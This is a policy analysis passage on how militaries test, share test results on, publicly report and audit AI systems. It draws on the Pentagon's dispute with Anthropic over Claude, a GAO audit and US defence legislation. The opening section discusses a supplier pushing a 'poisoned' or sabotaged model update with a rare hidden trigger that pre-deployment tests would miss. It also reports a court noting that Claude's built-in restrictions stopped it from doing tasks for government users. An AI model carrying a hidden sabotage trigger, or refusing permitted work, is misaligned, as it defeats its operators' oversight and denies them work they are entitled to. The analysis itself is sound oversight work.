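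The Pentagon's case came mainly from a memorandum in which Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data. In a later declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. A supplier that might refuse a request during a battle is a serious problem for a commander, whatever its reasons.

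Anthropic replied that it had no access to Claude after deployment and no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). The government did not rebut the company's evidence for this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Copies of Claude on the department's systems are static, and Anthropic can't change them, shut them down or see what users type. To update Claude, the company has to train a new model that replaces the old one. The department and its cloud providers test each new model against baselines and human answers before approving it for operations. The two usage limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

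During the case, the Pentagon dropped its claim about access after deployment and focused on the risk that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. On 27 August, Judge Lin set aside the designation under one procurement law, finding it was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also noted that the official record did not explain why testing before deployment would miss drift or hidden biases.

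On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a broader law by two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The company's motives did not matter under that law. The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse wrote that it probably would (2026, *The D.C.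 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The two courts' points about updates are compatible, since a deployed copy can stay fixed while its replacement behaves differently. Testers can catch an ordinary decline by comparing the new version with the baseline, but they would probably miss deliberate sabotage. If a hidden fault appeared in one prompt in a million, a test of 3,000 prompts would have a 0.3 per cent chance of triggering it. The same problem arises with every supplier, and the Pentagon conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models. Excluding one company therefore does little to protect the department from a bad update by another. Keeping the last approved version ready to use would help more, at least until that version was badly out of date.

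The model is static, but an agent's instructions, tools and memory can still change. Anthropic could truthfully report that it had changed nothing even though a contractor such as Palantir had connected a new data source, or an officer had rewritten the agent's instructions. A duty to report changes therefore has to cover contractors and the department's own staff as well as the company that trained the model.

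## Whether one service can rely on another's test results

If the Army has tested a model and nobody has changed it since, the Navy may reasonably question whether it needs to test the model again. If three services each run a full test, they occupy specialists whom none of them can spare. A single test needs fewer specialists, but it covers only the first service's conditions, and the others may use the model quite differently.

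### One model on three platforms

Suppose an army approves software that recognises military vehicles in images from a camera on a scout car. In the army's trial, the software found 94 per cent of military vehicles and mistook 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. The navy wants to use the same version to watch a coastal road from a ship, and the air force wants it for a reconnaissance aircraft.

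Even with identical cameras, the three services would give the software very different pictures. If the camera spreads 2,000 pixels across a 10-degree view, a seven-metre truck seen side-on from the scout car one kilometre away is about 80 pixels long in the image. From a ship eight kilometres away, it is about 10 pixels long. From an aircraft five kilometres overhead, it is about 16 pixels by 6, and the image shows its roof, which the scout car's images never show. The army's 94 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what the software will find from the ship or the aircraft.

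Suppose the ship sails close enough for the software to match its army scores exactly. In the army's trial of 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles, the software made 470 correct reports and 10 false ones, so about 98 per cent of its reports were right. On the coastal road, only 20 vehicles in 1,000 are military. The software would find about 19 of them and wrongly report about 20 civilian vehicles as military, so roughly half its reports would be wrong. The navy can work this out without a new trial, but only if the army's record gives both error rates and the navy knows what mix of traffic to expect.

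The crews also differ in how well they can check a report. Soldiers in the scout car may have five minutes to check it through binoculars, while a pilot may have fifteen seconds. The ship might pass its reports to a missile battery whose crew never sees the image. The table sorts the army's evidence by how useful it is to the other two services.

| Evidence from the army | Use to the navy and air force | What they still have to do |
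|---|---|---|
| Known weaknesses, such as confusing fuel tankers with missile launchers | High, as warnings | Look for weaknesses that appear only from the sea or the air |
| Records of the training data | High, for the same version | Check whether the data included views like theirs |
| Security tests of the model | Fairly high | Test their own network links, and tricks such as patterns painted on roofs |
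| Recognition scores | Low, unless conditions match | Measure again with their own sensor, viewing angle and background |
| Trials with crews | Low | Repeat with their own crews at the speed they work |
| The decision that the error rate was acceptable | None | Decide again, from what their own mistakes would cause |

A service can rely on another's failed test more safely than on a passed one. If the army finds that the software confuses tankers with launchers, the air force should assume it has the same problem until its own tests show otherwise. But if the software passes the army's tests, the air force has still learned little about whether it can tell the two apart from above. In its guidebook on testing AI, the Department of Defense (2025) adds that frequent configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests.

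A small trial can show whether the army's score is badly wrong for the air force's aircraft. Suppose the air force tests the software on 200 military vehicles seen from the air. If the software finds 170, or 85 per cent, the true rate is probably between 79 and 89 per cent, and the air force should discard the army's figure. If it finds 186, or 93 per cent, the true rate is probably between 89 and 96 per cent, which agrees with the army's result but does not quite establish a rate of at least 90 per cent. Adding the army's 500 military vehicles to the sample would narrow the range, but only by assuming that the software performs equally well from the ground and the air, which is what the trial is meant to test.

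### What sharing requires

Services can compare test results only if they measure the same thing. Suppose the software recognises a vehicle in 60 per cent of single video frames. If its mistakes in different frames are independent, it recognises the vehicle in at least one of three frames about 94 per cent of the time. An army that scores each vehicle over three frames would report 94 per cent, and a navy that scores each frame would report 60 per cent. Someone reading both reports could wrongly conclude that the software performs worse at sea. A common record format should therefore include definitions and raw counts for each condition, so that another service can recalculate the scores.

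The record must also identify what the testers examined. "Version 3" is too vague if the navy has compressed the model to fit a smaller computer, or lowered the confidence threshold for reporting a vehicle. Testers can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model file. They would still have to list the settings, camera and computer separately. For an agent, they would add its instructions, tools and starting memory.

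A register of approved systems could then show which versions each service uses, within what operating envelope and with what known faults. If the air force discovers that a new camouflage pattern defeats the software, it can look up who else uses that version and warn them the same day. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025), a section of the annual defence act, would provide some of this information for intelligence agencies. It requires the Chief Information Officer to identify AI systems that agencies can reuse, and agencies to track how their systems perform.

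The White House memorandum of June 2026 also ordered defence, energy and intelligence officials to start joint exchanges of data and models within 120 days, across several separate secure networks. The memorandum does not require them to include a model's test record when they share the model. A service might therefore find it easier to obtain a model than to learn how it failed elsewhere.

The services also need to settle who is responsible when shared test results prove wrong. Suppose the air force relies on the army's security tests, and an enemy exploits a vulnerability that the army missed. If the army takes all the blame, it will be reluctant to share its next results, but if nobody does, the air force has little reason to check the results it uses. A sensible rule would make the army responsible for an accurate and complete record, including failures, and the air force responsible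 for deciding whether that record fits its own use. British policy on foreign AI is close to this, since a British officer must be satisfied that the system meets British rules.

### The Pentagon's frameworks and shared tools

In May 2024 the Chief Digital and AI Office, or CDAO, published four frameworks for testing AI. CDAO (2024) describes what each one covers:

- **Model:** the data and algorithms, including bias, resilience and monitoring for drift.
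- **Systems integration:** whether the AI works reliably and securely with the equipment around it.
- **Human systems integration:** users' trust and mental workload, and how well they can understand the AI.
- **Operational:** whether the whole system is effective, suitable and survivable in realistic conditions.

This division suits sharing test results quite well. The army could give the navy most of its work under the model framework and some of its integration work, but the navy would have to repeat most of the work under the other two frameworks. However, the office presents the frameworks as guidance, so each service is free to ignore another's results. The office called them a first step towards more detailed guidebooks.

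The Department of Defense manual on operational testing is binding on every service. An army record that follows it should already contain the model cards and data cards the navy needs, except for generative AI, which the manual does not cover.

The office also runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC, which supplies software for testing models and making the results reproducible and traceable, according to CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness*. *CDAO JATIC* (2024), by the contractor Kitware, shows a tool that displays a test dataset beside a transformed copy. With a tool like this, the navy could shrink and blur the army's images to imitate a view from eight kilometres before booking time on a ship. But transforming the images could not reveal the roof of a truck that the army had photographed from the side.

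In the *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered a team led by the CDAO to write a more formal common framework by 1 June 2027. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, and rules for using other government agencies' assessments. The team must also find ways for the department's components to work together on testing. The department then has until 1 January 2028 to assess all its major AI systems. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department had still not set up this team by August 2026, two months after the legal deadline.

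The law names the officials who must have representatives on the team, including the services' AI, information and purchasing chiefs. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and the services' operational test agencies are not on the list, although the Secretary may add them. Unless they are added, the people who test AI with real crews would have to apply a common standard written by the people who buy it.

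The framework may also miss some dangerous systems. To count as "major", a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and meet other conditions. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warn in *The NDAA* that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer users. They also think the timetable is slow, since companies release new frontier models many times a year.

The threshold is especially awkward for shared models. Suppose 200 people use the vehicle-recognition software in the Army, 150 in the Navy and 200 in the Air Force. If officials count it as one system, it has 550 users and could qualify as major. If they count it as three systems, none qualifies. The services could therefore avoid the common assessment, even unintentionally, by giving the same software three names.

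### The standard methods ordered for October 2026

The June memorandum could have given the services common methods much sooner. It required the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October. The methods had to cover "conformity verification", which presumably means checking that a system meets a set standard, and the upkeep of high-security systems. Both would help one service rely on another's results. For example, the navy could check that its copy of a system matched the one the army had tested, and the two could agree how long the test results would remain valid.

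No such methods appear to have been published by early December, so outsiders can't tell what they contain. The agencies may still have met their deadline, which was for submitting the methods to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The memorandum sets no date for finishing the review and calls for publication only "where appropriate". In October the NSA (2026) and other agencies published guidance on what they call super intelligence, but it is about how organisations should prepare for and manage incidents.

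Classified methods could still help the services, whose testers can get clearance to read them. A small supplier without cleared staff would benefit less, because it could not run the tests itself before offering its software.

### Unmanned systems across the services

Two changes in 2026 could put one official or headquarters in charge of systems that several services use. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that at the start of July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. It is unclear whether this manager has any testing duties.

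On 30 September Hegseth announced the second change, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the command's task as advancing autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up a component command. Several components could then have drones that use the same recognition software.

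The command is still partly a proposal. Vincent reports that creating it requires legislation, and that its planners had until 31 December to confer with Congress about purchasing powers and other "service-like authorities". If Congress does not act, the planners expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money is supposed to come from a budget bill that may not pass.

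No public source appears to specify who will test systems for the command. Its approved mission, to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned systems, does not mention testing. If the present arrangement continues, the services' test agencies would presumably test the systems their own services' components use, and the Director would still approve test plans for major programmes.

A joint command could make sharing test results much easier. If it bought the same drone for every service, it could write a single contract that gave all the testers access to the training data and required one record format. But it would also want its drones to succeed. If it gained the power both to buy systems and to choose their testers, it would have the same conflict of interest as a service that tests its own equipment, with fewer outsiders to notice a mistake.

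### Who should do the testing?

A central test body would make the best use of scarce specialists. If a supplier updates a model every month and three services test each update separately, they run 36 rounds of tests a year, while a central body would run 12. A central body would also apply one set of definitions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues for a standard framework of tasks and measures for comparing models and exposing gaps in their performance.

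The government is already looking for a system that could do some of this. ExecutiveGov reports that the project, Mystic Depot, would test newly released models against benchmarks for particular missions and examine whether people and AI together do better than either alone. A central platform could run the benchmarks for everyone, but the results for teams of people and AI would depend on whose people took part.

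Central testing can also spread a mistake. Suppose any one test has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious fault. With a single central test, there is a 20 per cent chance that all three services field the faulty system. If each service tests separately and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the fault is 0.8 per cent. Repeating the test is therefore useful, provided that a service that finds the fault tells the others. The benefit shrinks if all three use the same images and methods, because they will tend to miss the same things.

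The services' own test organisations are better placed to find faults that depend on a particular crew or sensor. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommends that the Air Force appoint a senior official for AI testing who reports to its Secretary, with the money and authority to change how the whole service works. Such an official could order trials on real aircraft, which a central laboratory would have to negotiate for. But if each service builds its own organisation, the services will compete for the same few experts, and their records may be hard to compare.

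As a compromise, one team can test the model, its data and its security for all the services, and each service can then test the model with its own equipment and crews. Suppose a full test takes one team 12 weeks, so three services testing separately use 36 team-weeks. If half the work is common, the shared test takes six weeks and each service's own test takes another six, for a total of 24 team-weeks. If only one week is common, the total is 34, and keeping the shared records could easily take more than the two team-weeks saved.

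The main danger is that a busy service will treat a pass in the core test as approval to field the system. The core team can make this less likely by listing what it did not test, such as views from above, and by leaving that decision to someone who has seen the service's own test results.

The best arrangement depends largely on whether most faults appear on every platform or on only one, which the services could find out by pooling their records. If most appear on every platform, a central body would catch them most cheaply; otherwise, the services should do most of the testing. The two Navy boat accidents suggest that most faults are specific to one platform, since Reuters' source partly blamed poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside software. Two accidents are weak evidence, but for software that has to work with different sensors and crews, a shared core of tests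 with substantial additions by each service looks like the safest choice for now.

If staff in every service use the same drafting aid on the same kind of computer for the same paperwork, nearly all the evidence about it from one service would apply to the others, and a central test would probably be enough. If one service then started using it to write strike orders, that service would need to test it again.

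## What can be reported to the public

Armed forces can't publish everything in the test records they share with one another, because the records list the conditions in which the software fails, which an enemy could exploit. But the people who pay for these systems, or live where armies use them, have good reasons to ask whether anyone has tested them, and much of the answer wouldn't help an enemy.

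### What governments publish now

The most detailed public source has been the annual report of the US Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which covers weapons one programme at a time. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, learned from the edition for 2025 that only one of three tests of a new anti-radar missile at California's China Lake range had succeeded, and that a new jammer was "not suitable" for operational missions, mainly because it was unreliable. A taxpayer can tell that both programmes have problems, but an enemy would need to know much more to exploit them, such as which signals the jammer handles badly.

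The report leaves out programmes that the Director does not oversee. A GAO audit found that in February 2026 the Director's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 efforts on the faster middle-tier acquisition route, according to a letter of 12 August 2026 from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). GAO was concerned that the services may be using that route to avoid operational testing. An AI system bought this way could perform badly without this appearing in the public report.

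Some information appears only in restricted editions. The public report for 2021 left out performance data on more than 20 programmes, including the Navy's newest aircraft carriers, according to Breaking Defense (2022). Officials and Congress received a fuller edition containing "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but is kept from general release. The office's acting head said the services would ultimately decide which information to control (Breaking Defense, 2022). This lets a service help decide what the public learns about its own weak programmes. The law now requires the Director to give Congress an unrestricted version whenever the main report is classified or controlled.

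The Director is supposed to report by 31 January each year, according to PolicyRisk, but DOT&E's latest report is dated March 2026. On 30 July the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal. Readers now officially need a military access card, which is issued only after a background check.

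POGO, a group that monitors government spending and conduct, found that anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the website on 17 August, and it posted its own copies. It argues that the removal appears to break two laws, one requiring an unrestricted version of the Director's report and another requiring the Pentagon to post its legally required reports to Congress on a public website. The Pentagon has withheld the reports before. A spokeswoman told the Center for Public Integrity that the office had stopped posting them online after 2001, while a private publisher was charging for electronic access.

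Britain publishes more about its defence organisations than about their AI systems. The senior officers' report of October 2025 contains no counts of systems or incidents. The Ministry of Defence judges that local management of AI ethics is "appropriate to ethical risks held", but readers have no figures to check this against. If most of its organisations understand well which AI they use, as the ministry also reports, they could presumably count the systems.

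The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 requires periodic reports to Congress's defence committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Later reporting duties cover waivers of the Pentagon's senior review. None of these reports appears to be public, though the posting law that POGO cites seems to apply to any that are unclassified.

Government lists of AI uses have an even larger gap, because they can leave out military uses. American civilian agencies publish yearly inventories under a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. The rules exempt the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from listing their individual uses, and do not apply to AI within national security systems, such as those that control weapons or forces. The Department of Defense's exemption covers payroll tools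 as well as targeting aids. British departments publish records of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, but can withhold them on grounds such as national security.

### The policy due in September 2026

NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, could narrow the American gap. It requires OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for those systems, to issue a policy by 3 September on the use of AI in them. The policy must include "implementation and reporting requirements" and match the civilian rules as far as is appropriate. If it matched them closely, it would probably require some kind of inventory.

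No text of this policy appears to be public. It may exist in restricted form, since the memorandum doesn't require publication and a classified annex was due at the same time. The memorandum doesn't specify who should receive the reports. A separate clause, on exceptions for companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, requires agency heads to report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days. It doesn't mention Congress or the public.

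The delay, if there is one, matters because NSPM-11 also cancelled President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* and its guidance, which had told agencies to keep a yearly inventory of their high-impact AI uses. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the new memorandum only "pays lip service" to rights and privacy laws. Outsiders cannot judge the replacement rules on reporting until they can read them.

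### Reporting duties in the 2027 defence bill

Congress may reopen access to the Director's reports. The 8 December 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section headed "Deputy Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation; availability of annual reports". The heading in the House committee's June version, which came before the office took down its links, did not include "availability of annual reports". The addition looks like a response to the removal, though the bill was not yet law. Another section calls for a plan and report on drone-centred reconnaissance units and autonomous capabilities.

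The Senate committee's June draft would have gone further on AI. According to the Arms Control Association, it would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require autonomous weapons to record how they select targets. The repository would help testers even if it stayed secret, but the public would learn from it only if someone were required to publish totals.

The department also needs information from its suppliers before it can report on their models. Under a separate bipartisan bill, the Secretary would have to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These reports to the department would not automatically become public either.

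### The case for secrecy

Knowing when a system fails can be enough to defeat it. Suppose testers find that wet camouflage nets reduce the share of trucks that the software detects from 94 per cent to 40 per cent. An enemy who reads this can cover its trucks with wet nets, and the army might need months to collect new images and retrain the model. Publishing the software's confidence threshold could also help an enemy, who could use a similar model to adjust decoys until they scored just above it.

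Harmless details can also add up. One document might give the date of a software update, a second the brigade that received it, and a third the fact that nobody has re-tested the new version in snow. Together they would tell an enemy which brigade to attack, and in what weather. The Pentagon used this argument to defend removing the test reports. It warned that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

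AI does make such work easier. But almost any fact could be part of some damaging combination, so officials can't use this argument alone to decide what to withhold. They need to identify the combination they fear and the fact that completes it. The argument is also much weaker for old reports than for new ones, because foreign intelligence services have had up to 25 years to copy the old ones, and POGO's copies are available online. Responsible Statecraft asked whether future reports would appear only on the restricted site, and the official who defended the removal did not clarify this.

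Confidentiality can also make reporting more honest. A drone crew that nearly hits a friendly vehicle is more likely to admit it if the account goes to a safety team rather than a newspaper. This is a good reason to keep individual accounts private, but it doesn't apply to a yearly total of incidents that identifies nobody.

### The case for disclosure

Voters cannot consent to risks they have never heard of. They can have a view on whether the army should use a targeting aid whose tests are out of date without knowing how the aid works. If the government never reveals how often the army does this, voters cannot judge the practice and can only decide whether to trust the government in general.

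POGO told Defense News that Congress has used the Director's test reports in funding decisions (*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The defence committees, which write the defence bill, will still receive restricted editions. But everyone in Congress votes on the bill, and most members rely partly on journalists and outside experts to point out a failing programme.

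Publicity also puts pressure on weak programmes. Winslow Wheeler, a former Senate budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that revealing flaws publicly can interrupt a programme's funding, which angers its supporters. In 1986 Congress gave the Director's office responsibility for live-fire testing after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle. These examples come mainly from critics of the Pentagon, and they don't show how many faults publicity has fixed. But publicity also gives officials who fear a headline another reason to ask for an easy test. The remedy is independent control of the test plan, which the Director has for major programmes.

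Allies also have an interest in public reporting, because Dutch or Japanese troops operating beside an American unit could be harmed by its mistakes. Their governments can ask for details in private, but they may have to persuade their parliaments, which usually can't see American secrets. A public record of regular testing would make that easier.

Officials can resolve most of the conflict between secrecy and public reporting by separating facts about a system's weaknesses from facts about how the organisation manages it. Thresholds, failure conditions, test scores in particular weather and the sites where units use a system can all help an enemy. The number of systems in use, the dates when reviews were due, the number now overdue and the number of waivers mostly can't. Disclosing that the army has not finished three of the twelve re-tests due this year would be embarrassing, but it wouldn't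 show an enemy how to defeat a system. Some management facts should still stay secret, such as the date on which a navy withdrew its only system for stopping missiles.

### A model annual return

The table uses invented numbers to show what an army could count each year. A system has current evidence if testers have examined the version in use, for the tasks and places where units use it, and no re-test is due. Each system without current evidence appears in one of the next three rows.

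| At the end of the year | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 120 | 45 | 15 | 180 |
| With current evidence | 108 (90%) | 36 (80%) | 9 (60%) | 153 (85%) |
| Re-test due, deadline not passed | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Re-test overdue | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| In use under a waiver | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Withdrawn during the year | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The army also recorded 64 near misses, 11 incidents with minor damage or injury, and 2 with a death, a serious injury or a strike on the wrong target.

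Small counts can identify individual systems. If outsiders can guess which system the army withdrew, the "1" in the high-risk column confirms it. Statistical offices face a similar problem with figures about small towns, and they often hide any count below five. Hiding only one count is not enough, because if the army published the total of 13 overdue re-tests and the 5 in each of the two lower classes, anyone could subtract to find the missing 3.

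Grouping works better. The army could publish the number of systems without current evidence in each class (12, 9 and 6) and the reasons only for all classes together (5 due, 13 overdue and 9 waivers). Every published figure would then be at least five. A reader could work out only that between zero and six high-risk re-tests were overdue. The public would still learn the most important fact in the table, that only 60 per cent of high-risk systems have current evidence.

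An army that wanted to hide that fact could instead combine the medium- and high-risk classes and report current evidence for 45 of 60 systems, or 75 per cent, which sounds much better. Both versions protect the small counts equally well, so the rules should set the grouping before anyone sees the numbers.

The army could publish the number of serious incidents as a three-year total. If there were 1, 3 and 2 incidents in those years, it would report 6. It should then wait three years before publishing the next total. If it published a new three-year total every year, readers could subtract one total from the next and learn how the latest year's count differed from that of the year it replaced.

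### How a good return can hide a problem

The headline figure of 85 per cent is the easiest to misuse, because drafting aids and similar low-risk tools make up two thirds of the systems. The army could raise the figure by buying more of these tools and testing them quickly, without testing any more targeting aids.

Reclassifying systems can have the same effect. If officials moved the three high-risk systems with overdue re-tests into the medium class, the share of high-risk systems with current evidence would rise from 60 to 75 per cent without any new testing. A return should therefore show how many systems changed class during the year and in which direction. It should also show extended deadlines, since a re-test no longer counts as overdue once its deadline is extended.

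Counting each system once also leaves out how much units use it. Suppose the army's 15 high-risk systems make 10,000 recommendations a month, and the 6 without current evidence make 8,000 of them. Then 60 per cent of the systems have current evidence, but they make only 20 per cent of the recommendations. The monthly numbers could reveal the pace of operations, so the army might give them only to legislators and publish the yearly share of recommendations that come from systems with current evidence.

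Incident totals can mislead in the other direction. Suppose the army had 10 damaging incidents last year in 50,000 hours of use, and 13 this year in 130,000 hours. The total rose, but the rate halved, from 0.2 to 0.1 per thousand hours. A rise in reported near misses can be good news if crews have become more willing to report them. A return is much harder to misread if it gives several years of both incidents and hours of use.

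### What each reader should get

Some facts are too sensitive to publish but are needed to hold the army to account. A report with three levels of detail can address this.

| Subject | Public | Cleared legislators | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Counts by risk class | Names, uses and ratings | The full register, including deleted entries |
| Tests | Share with current evidence | Main results and known weaknesses | Plans, raw data and software versions |
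| Waivers | Number and average length | Reasons, and who approved each one | The correspondence behind them |
| Overdue re-tests | Number and longest delay | Which systems, and what units do meanwhile | Schedules and staffing records |
| Incidents | Totals by severity | Accounts of the serious ones | Logs and witness statements |

The public version should come out on a fixed date each year, include the definitions, and state whether it leaves out any secret programmes. Delaying the figures by several months would make them less useful to an enemy but not much less useful to voters.

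Legislators with security clearances need the names of systems because they may have to stop funding a particular one. They usually have few staff with the clearance and technical knowledge to understand a test report. They also can't describe a secret weakness in public to win support for fixing it, but they can cite the public counts. For example, a senator can complain that six high-risk systems lack current evidence without revealing which six.

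Auditors need the raw records to check whether the other two versions are true. Even with access, their findings may not reach anyone else. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Pentagon blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter in the summer of 2026 on the grounds that it contained controlled information. To prevent this, lawmakers could require the department to approve an unrestricted summary within, say, 60 days and to explain each deletion to the cleared legislators.

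### Exchanges between states

Governments can share information with each other that they would not publish. DOT&E's report for 2024 described a memorandum of understanding with Japan that allows the two countries to run joint test projects. This could be useful for AI because each country could try the same software with its own crews and on its own terrain. However, the memorandum only allows joint work and doesn't show what results they have shared.

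Allies that use the same software have the most to gain from sharing warnings. If a Japanese unit found that an update made a drone misread heavy rain as an obstacle, American units would want to know that day. The warning would have to name the version and the conditions, so it could go only to governments trusted with those details. Commercial interests may also limit what is shared. A country that hopes to export the drone has a reason to describe the fault vaguely, and the supplier may claim that the details are a trade secret.

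Many more countries have made general commitments. Dozens have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, but it is not legally binding and sets no common reporting format that would let governments compare their records.

Rival countries could safely exchange something like the public return, along with their definitions and a contact for urgent questions after an accident. They would still need to agree on what counts as a high-risk system or an incident. Otherwise, a country that carefully counts every near miss would look more dangerous than one that counts only deaths.

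Countries with better figures also tend to be the ones that report voluntarily. Suppose five countries have current evidence for 90 per cent of their high-risk systems and five others for 50 per cent. If only the first five report, the published average is 90 per cent, while the true average across all ten is 70. Readers should therefore check which countries have not reported. A government can also stop reporting when its figures get worse or a war begins, which is when other countries would most want to see them.

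## How compliance with testing rules can be checked

If an army reports that 60 per cent of its high-risk systems have current test evidence, that figure rests mostly on what its own programme offices have told it. Compliance monitoring means checking whether those offices ran the required tests, obtained the approvals and held the reviews, and whether any of this had an effect. Armed forces have published little about how well they do this for AI. The best evidence is a GAO audit of the Pentagon, published on 14 October 2026.

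### The GAO audit

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (report GAO-27-107837) covers Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy, partly so that troops will adopt them faster. The programme is based on six tenets from a May 2021 memorandum and a 2022 plan that lists 64 tasks. The Chief Digital and AI Office provides guidance, and the services and agencies, called "components", are supposed to put it into practice.

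In April 2026 the office's own records listed 29 of the 64 tasks as unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The division that runs the programme had permission to fill ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February.

A council where components discuss common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) recounts that, during the gap, four components ran into difficulties that the council might have eased. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and struggled to find out what other components did. GAO warns that the council could stop meeting again because it still has no charter saying how often it must meet.

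Even a finished task is weak evidence of safety. One of the first tasks the components completed was appointing people to lead on responsible AI. A task list can show that each component has such a person, but not whether that person ever stopped a unit from using an untested system. To find out, the department could compare the share of re-tests done on time before and after the appointments.

Between June and August 2025, GAO also surveyed ten components, including all the armed services and several intelligence and combat support agencies. Each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

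| What officials told GAO about their project | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| The component had taken at least one step on governance | 10 |
| Guidance set up an oversight body, or had begun to | 9 |
| Guidance had begun to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
| The office had identified operational risks | 6 |
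| No requirement for the project matched the tenets | 4 |

The four projects in the last row had not necessarily broken a rule, although that row looks the most damning. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction. She also said that some projects were at an early stage, which could explain why three officials didn't know about monitoring (NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). The six offices that had found risks may have looked harder than the others.

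As GAO cautions, ten selected projects can't show how common these problems are. The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had picked its ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. But the ten cases are enough to show that a problem exists, because at least four projects had no requirement that matched the department's tenets about four years after it set them out. The officials were describing their own projects, so they were probably more likely to leave out problems than to invent them.

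GAO recommended that the department write a charter for the council and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email but had done neither by 22 October, and it did not answer when NPR asked for a date. Its promise on staffing is hard to reconcile with officials' earlier statement to GAO that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies while the office was restructuring.

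### A report, a sound test and a matching system

A monitor who wants to know whether an army has complied with its testing rules for the truck-finding software can check three different things.

- **The document exists.** The monitor opens the file and looks for a test report, a date and a signature. This takes minutes and requires no knowledge of AI.
- **Testers ran the test properly.** A specialist recounts the 940 trucks from the raw results, searches for test images that also appear in the training data, and asks whether the crew was typical and whether anyone left out bad runs.
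- **The fielded system still matches the test.** Someone visits a unit and compares the hash of its installed model with the one in the test record. They also check the settings, the camera and, for an agent, its tools and memory, then ask where the unit uses the system and for what.

Checking that test documents exist is the easiest way to monitor compliance, because they are all in one place and the people who wrote them want the monitor to find them. It also reveals the least, since a report on a poor test of an old version would pass. Suppose a monitor examines 20 of an army's systems. Nineteen have a test report, 14 of those reports describe a sound test, and 9 of those 14 systems still match the version tested. The army could truthfully report compliance of 95, 70 or 45 per cent, depending on which check it used.

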